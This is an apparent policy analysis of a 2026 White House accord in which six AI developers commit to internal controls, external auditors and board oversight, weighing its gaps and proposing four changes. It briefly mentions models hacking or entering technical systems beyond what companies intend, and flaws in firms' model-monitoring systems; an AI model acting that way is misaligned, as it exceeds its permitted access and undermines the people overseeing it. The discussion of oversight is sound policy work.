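President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The document also has a more accurate title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the December schedule lists SpaceX instead. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 White House commitments, are not among the six.

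The accord has four parts, which Rugaber and colleagues and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quote and summarize:

1. Each company adopts "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they act as the company intends.
2. An internal team gets enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in ways the company didn't intend.
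3. An "independent external auditor" assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of the board of directors evaluates the reports of the internal and external auditors.

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. When reporters asked about misuse of the models, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch bad actors. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

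The accord's only statement on future law is that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, which commits nobody to anything. The administration doesn't seem eager to legislate. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made earlier congressional proposals obsolete.

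The November elections may have changed the odds a little. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes a "blue tidal wave" and predicts more congressional oversight and enforcement in the coming year. Several bills are already pending. Still, Congress can hold an oversight hearing much more easily than it can pass a law the president opposes.

### The December schedule

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

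| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check on compliance |

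The board meeting is only an aim. There is also no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

The order of the deadlines is a bigger problem than the missing date. Companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards that the auditors will presumably check. A company could easily spend January asking its new auditor to help write those standards, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about firms reviewing controls they helped design. If the board committee meets by January 31, it will probably also have no audit results to discuss.

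The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, appears to be the body Trump described at the signing, when he suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and the schedule is its main visible product so far. It is unclear whether the task force will read the audit reports, or what it could do about a company that misses a date. Semafor calls the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

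### The accord, task by task

The verdicts below are based on the four commitments and the five dates. "Not yet known" means a document due by January could answer the question.

| Task | What the accord provides | Nearest defense precedent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing precise commitments | Five dated steps, but each company decides what "robust" and "minimum" mean | Six broad principles with an 18-question form | Partly present |
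| Making internal staff independent | A monitoring team and a board committee, with no stated rule on who can appoint or dismiss the team's head | The Packard Commission's advice that auditors have a direct line to the board | Partly present |
| Disclosing failures | Reports to the company's own directors | The 1986 promise to disclose violations to the government, largely compulsory since 2008 | Absent |
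| Choosing and empowering auditors | An outside auditor whom the company selects, with no minimum qualifications or access | Contractors' own accountants, who confirmed that procedures existed | Partly present |
| Setting consequences for breach | None | Suspension and debarment by the contractors' main customer | Absent |
| Measuring results | Nothing so far, though the roadmaps could add measures | A questionnaire that every signatory passed | Not yet known |

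The dates add precision. Before December 3 nobody could have called a company late, but on January 1 a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. However, all five steps show only that a document exists or a procedure runs.

A company could do everything on the schedule without changing how it builds or releases models. In December it could rename its existing safety group, sign a contract with a consulting firm to review one policy, and publish a two-page roadmap. In January it could adopt a standard requiring staff to test every model before release, as they already do, and have three directors meet for an hour. None of the six companies has to behave this way, and some almost certainly won't, but completing the schedule doesn't show whether a company takes the accord seriously.

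The second commitment, on the authority of internal staff, addresses a known failure. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported from company emails that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball's summary of the report, executives had called for faster testing, and the tests were then run without adequate security checks. Those employees needed someone with the power to delay the tests. A team that reports to the executive in charge of the launch would meet the December deadline, but its concerns might also be ignored.

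The lack of a disclosure duty is the accord's most surprising weakness, because even the voluntary pledge of 1986 included a promise to disclose. In the earlier example, a company's testers reused an older model's results on biological weapons. The company's internal team could discover the mistake, the auditor could confirm it, and the board committee could order new tests. All four parts of the accord would have worked as intended, yet neither the government nor the public would know that the company had released an untested model.

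The accord's auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls work, which goes further than the DII, whose accountants published no opinion on whether a defense contractor's program was effective. The value of these assessments depends on who the auditors are and what they can see. Desai finds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor.

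Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes the related point in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that, without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones on price. Both critics sell audits and would probably gain from rules that favor accredited firms, but they are still right about the incentive, since a company that wants a cheap and favorable report can shop for one.

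The word "hire" could be read to exclude unpaid evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI already give access to outside evaluators, some of whom refuse payment to stay independent. If those evaluators don't count, a company might have to add a paid, less independent auditor to meet the deadline. The task force could fix this with one sentence of guidance.

Companies can find something close to a ready-made audit. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA (the American accountants' professional body) and AIUC (which certifies AI agents). It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Quarterly testing suits the pace of AI much better than the DII's three-year cycle. A frontier company would need other tests, such as whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and few accountants could judge those.

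A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it, but could still be taken to court on other grounds. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs allege a violation of a California computer crime law. They could have brought that claim without the accord. Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned share offering.

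The accord's main legal effect may be on what companies later say about it. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that falsely claimed its auditor had approved its controls could be liable for deception, especially if it was selling shares at the time. A company that admitted missing the January deadline would probably be safe. The law therefore offers some protection against false claims about the accord, but doesn't penalize companies for ignoring it.

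The last verdict could change soon. The roadmaps might include figures such as the share of planted violations that monitors catch, but no company has to include any. A baseline would need data from before January 31, which is less than two months away. The companies could reconstruct some of that data from logs they already keep.

The accord's own effect will also be hard to isolate, since all six companies signed on the same day. Amazon and Microsoft are the closest available comparison group, but a poor one, because there are only two of them and they may adopt the same controls anyway.

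### Is a weak accord better than none?

Supporters can point first to speed. The companies are due to have teams and auditors in place about three months after signing, while most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals in Congress, would start only 18 months after it became law. This is a good argument for having an accord, though companies can hire people and write documents quickly, but nobody knows how soon they can make the controls work.

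A second argument is that the companies understand their models and the government mostly doesn't. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into the models because they are so complex. Huang said that developers are creating technology to advance safety as well as capabilities, and saw no conflict between the two. The Packard Commission reasoned similarly about contractors' internal controls. But outside evaluators have already found flaws in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the models' complexity is a better reason to give good outsiders more time and access than to do without them.

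Others defend the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg called it "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Defense history gives this view some support, since the contractors' principles shaped the sentencing rules five years later. But that history also suggests that if lawmakers eventually copy the companies' "minimum" standards, a low minimum could last a long time.

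The critics doubt that voluntary steps can work at all. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm is through "robust legal liability", regulation, and a change in the race that drives companies to make unsafe decisions. Basu sums up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei, who signed, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", even though that is the subject of the agreement.

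Pascal is right that the accord does nothing about the race. But "the only way" goes too far, because some voluntary arrangements have reduced harm, as peer inspection in nuclear power probably did, and liability works badly when the damage is more than any company could pay for. The two sides mostly disagree about how the accord will affect later legislation. Congress could treat it as a trial run, in which case even weak terms could produce useful evidence about which controls work, or as a reason to wait, which could leave the country for years with an agreement that no one can enforce.

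The task force's response the first time a company misses a deadline would help settle this. So would the signatories' support for, or opposition to, a bill that would make their four commitments compulsory.

### Four changes

The first change would be to publish each auditor's report and name the company it covers. The DII's group totals hid its weak programs. METR's public reviews of Anthropic show that an evaluator can criticize a named company and keep working with it. Each report should state what the auditor examined, what the company excluded or refused to show, and whether the auditor reviewed documents, examined records or tried to defeat the controls. Desai also wants reports to state their scope, limits and material findings clearly.

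The drawbacks are mainly legal and competitive. Plaintiffs will quote the reports, rivals will study them, and companies will have to leave out security flaws until they have fixed them. Some companies may respond by choosing a narrow audit, which is why the list of exclusions matters so much.

The second change would fix the term of the outside audits. The companies could commit, until the end of 2031, to an examination of every major model and a yearly test of whether the controls work. They could shorten or weaken this commitment only with the agreement of a body they don't control and after 60 days' public notice. These limits matter because a committee of executives from the DII's signatory companies relaxed its outside check after five years and then made it unnecessary. Requiring a test of effectiveness is just as important, because outside certification in the chemical industry had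 no detectable effect on accidents.

This would take scarce people more than money. Suppose that each of the six companies releases four major models a year, and that an examination takes four specialists six weeks:

*6 companies × 4 models × 4 people × 6 weeks = 576 person-weeks*

That is about 12 full-time people, not counting the yearly tests. The companies could easily afford them, but METR has assigned six people to Anthropic alone, and few others in the field have the right skills. A fixed term could also lock in tests that soon go out of date, so the promise should specify how often outsiders check but not which methods they use.

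Disclosure is the third gap to close. Signatories would have 15 days to tell a named agency about a skipped test or safeguard, or about false information given to their auditor or board. The roughly tenfold rise in defense contractors' disclosures may have several causes, but it is the best available evidence that companies report more when they have to.

The agency would need technical staff to sort through many minor reports, and companies would want a promise of leniency that only the relevant authorities could give. The task force may not be the right recipient because the director of national intelligence leads it, and an intelligence official may be inclined to keep the reports secret.

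The fourth change would add a consequence for breaches. The mildest option would take almost no effort: the task force could publish a table on February 1 showing which companies had met each deadline. If a company left a serious violation uncorrected, federal agencies could stop adopting its new models but keep using the ones they have. The poor results of the chemical industry's pledge, which had no real penalty at first, suggest that some penalty is necessary. The defense record suggests keeping the penalty small enough that agencies will impose it, because the largest contractors lost almost no government business after fraud allegations.

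A purchasing freeze would leave agencies without a better model for some months. It would barely affect Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. It might also discourage companies from signing, particularly after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over limits the company had placed on its own models. The task force would therefore have to list the punishable violations before anyone signed.

The companies could make the first two changes themselves by writing them into the standards due on January 31, although the second also needs an outside body willing to enforce it. The other two need an agency to receive the reports and act on them, and so far the administration hasn't offered one.
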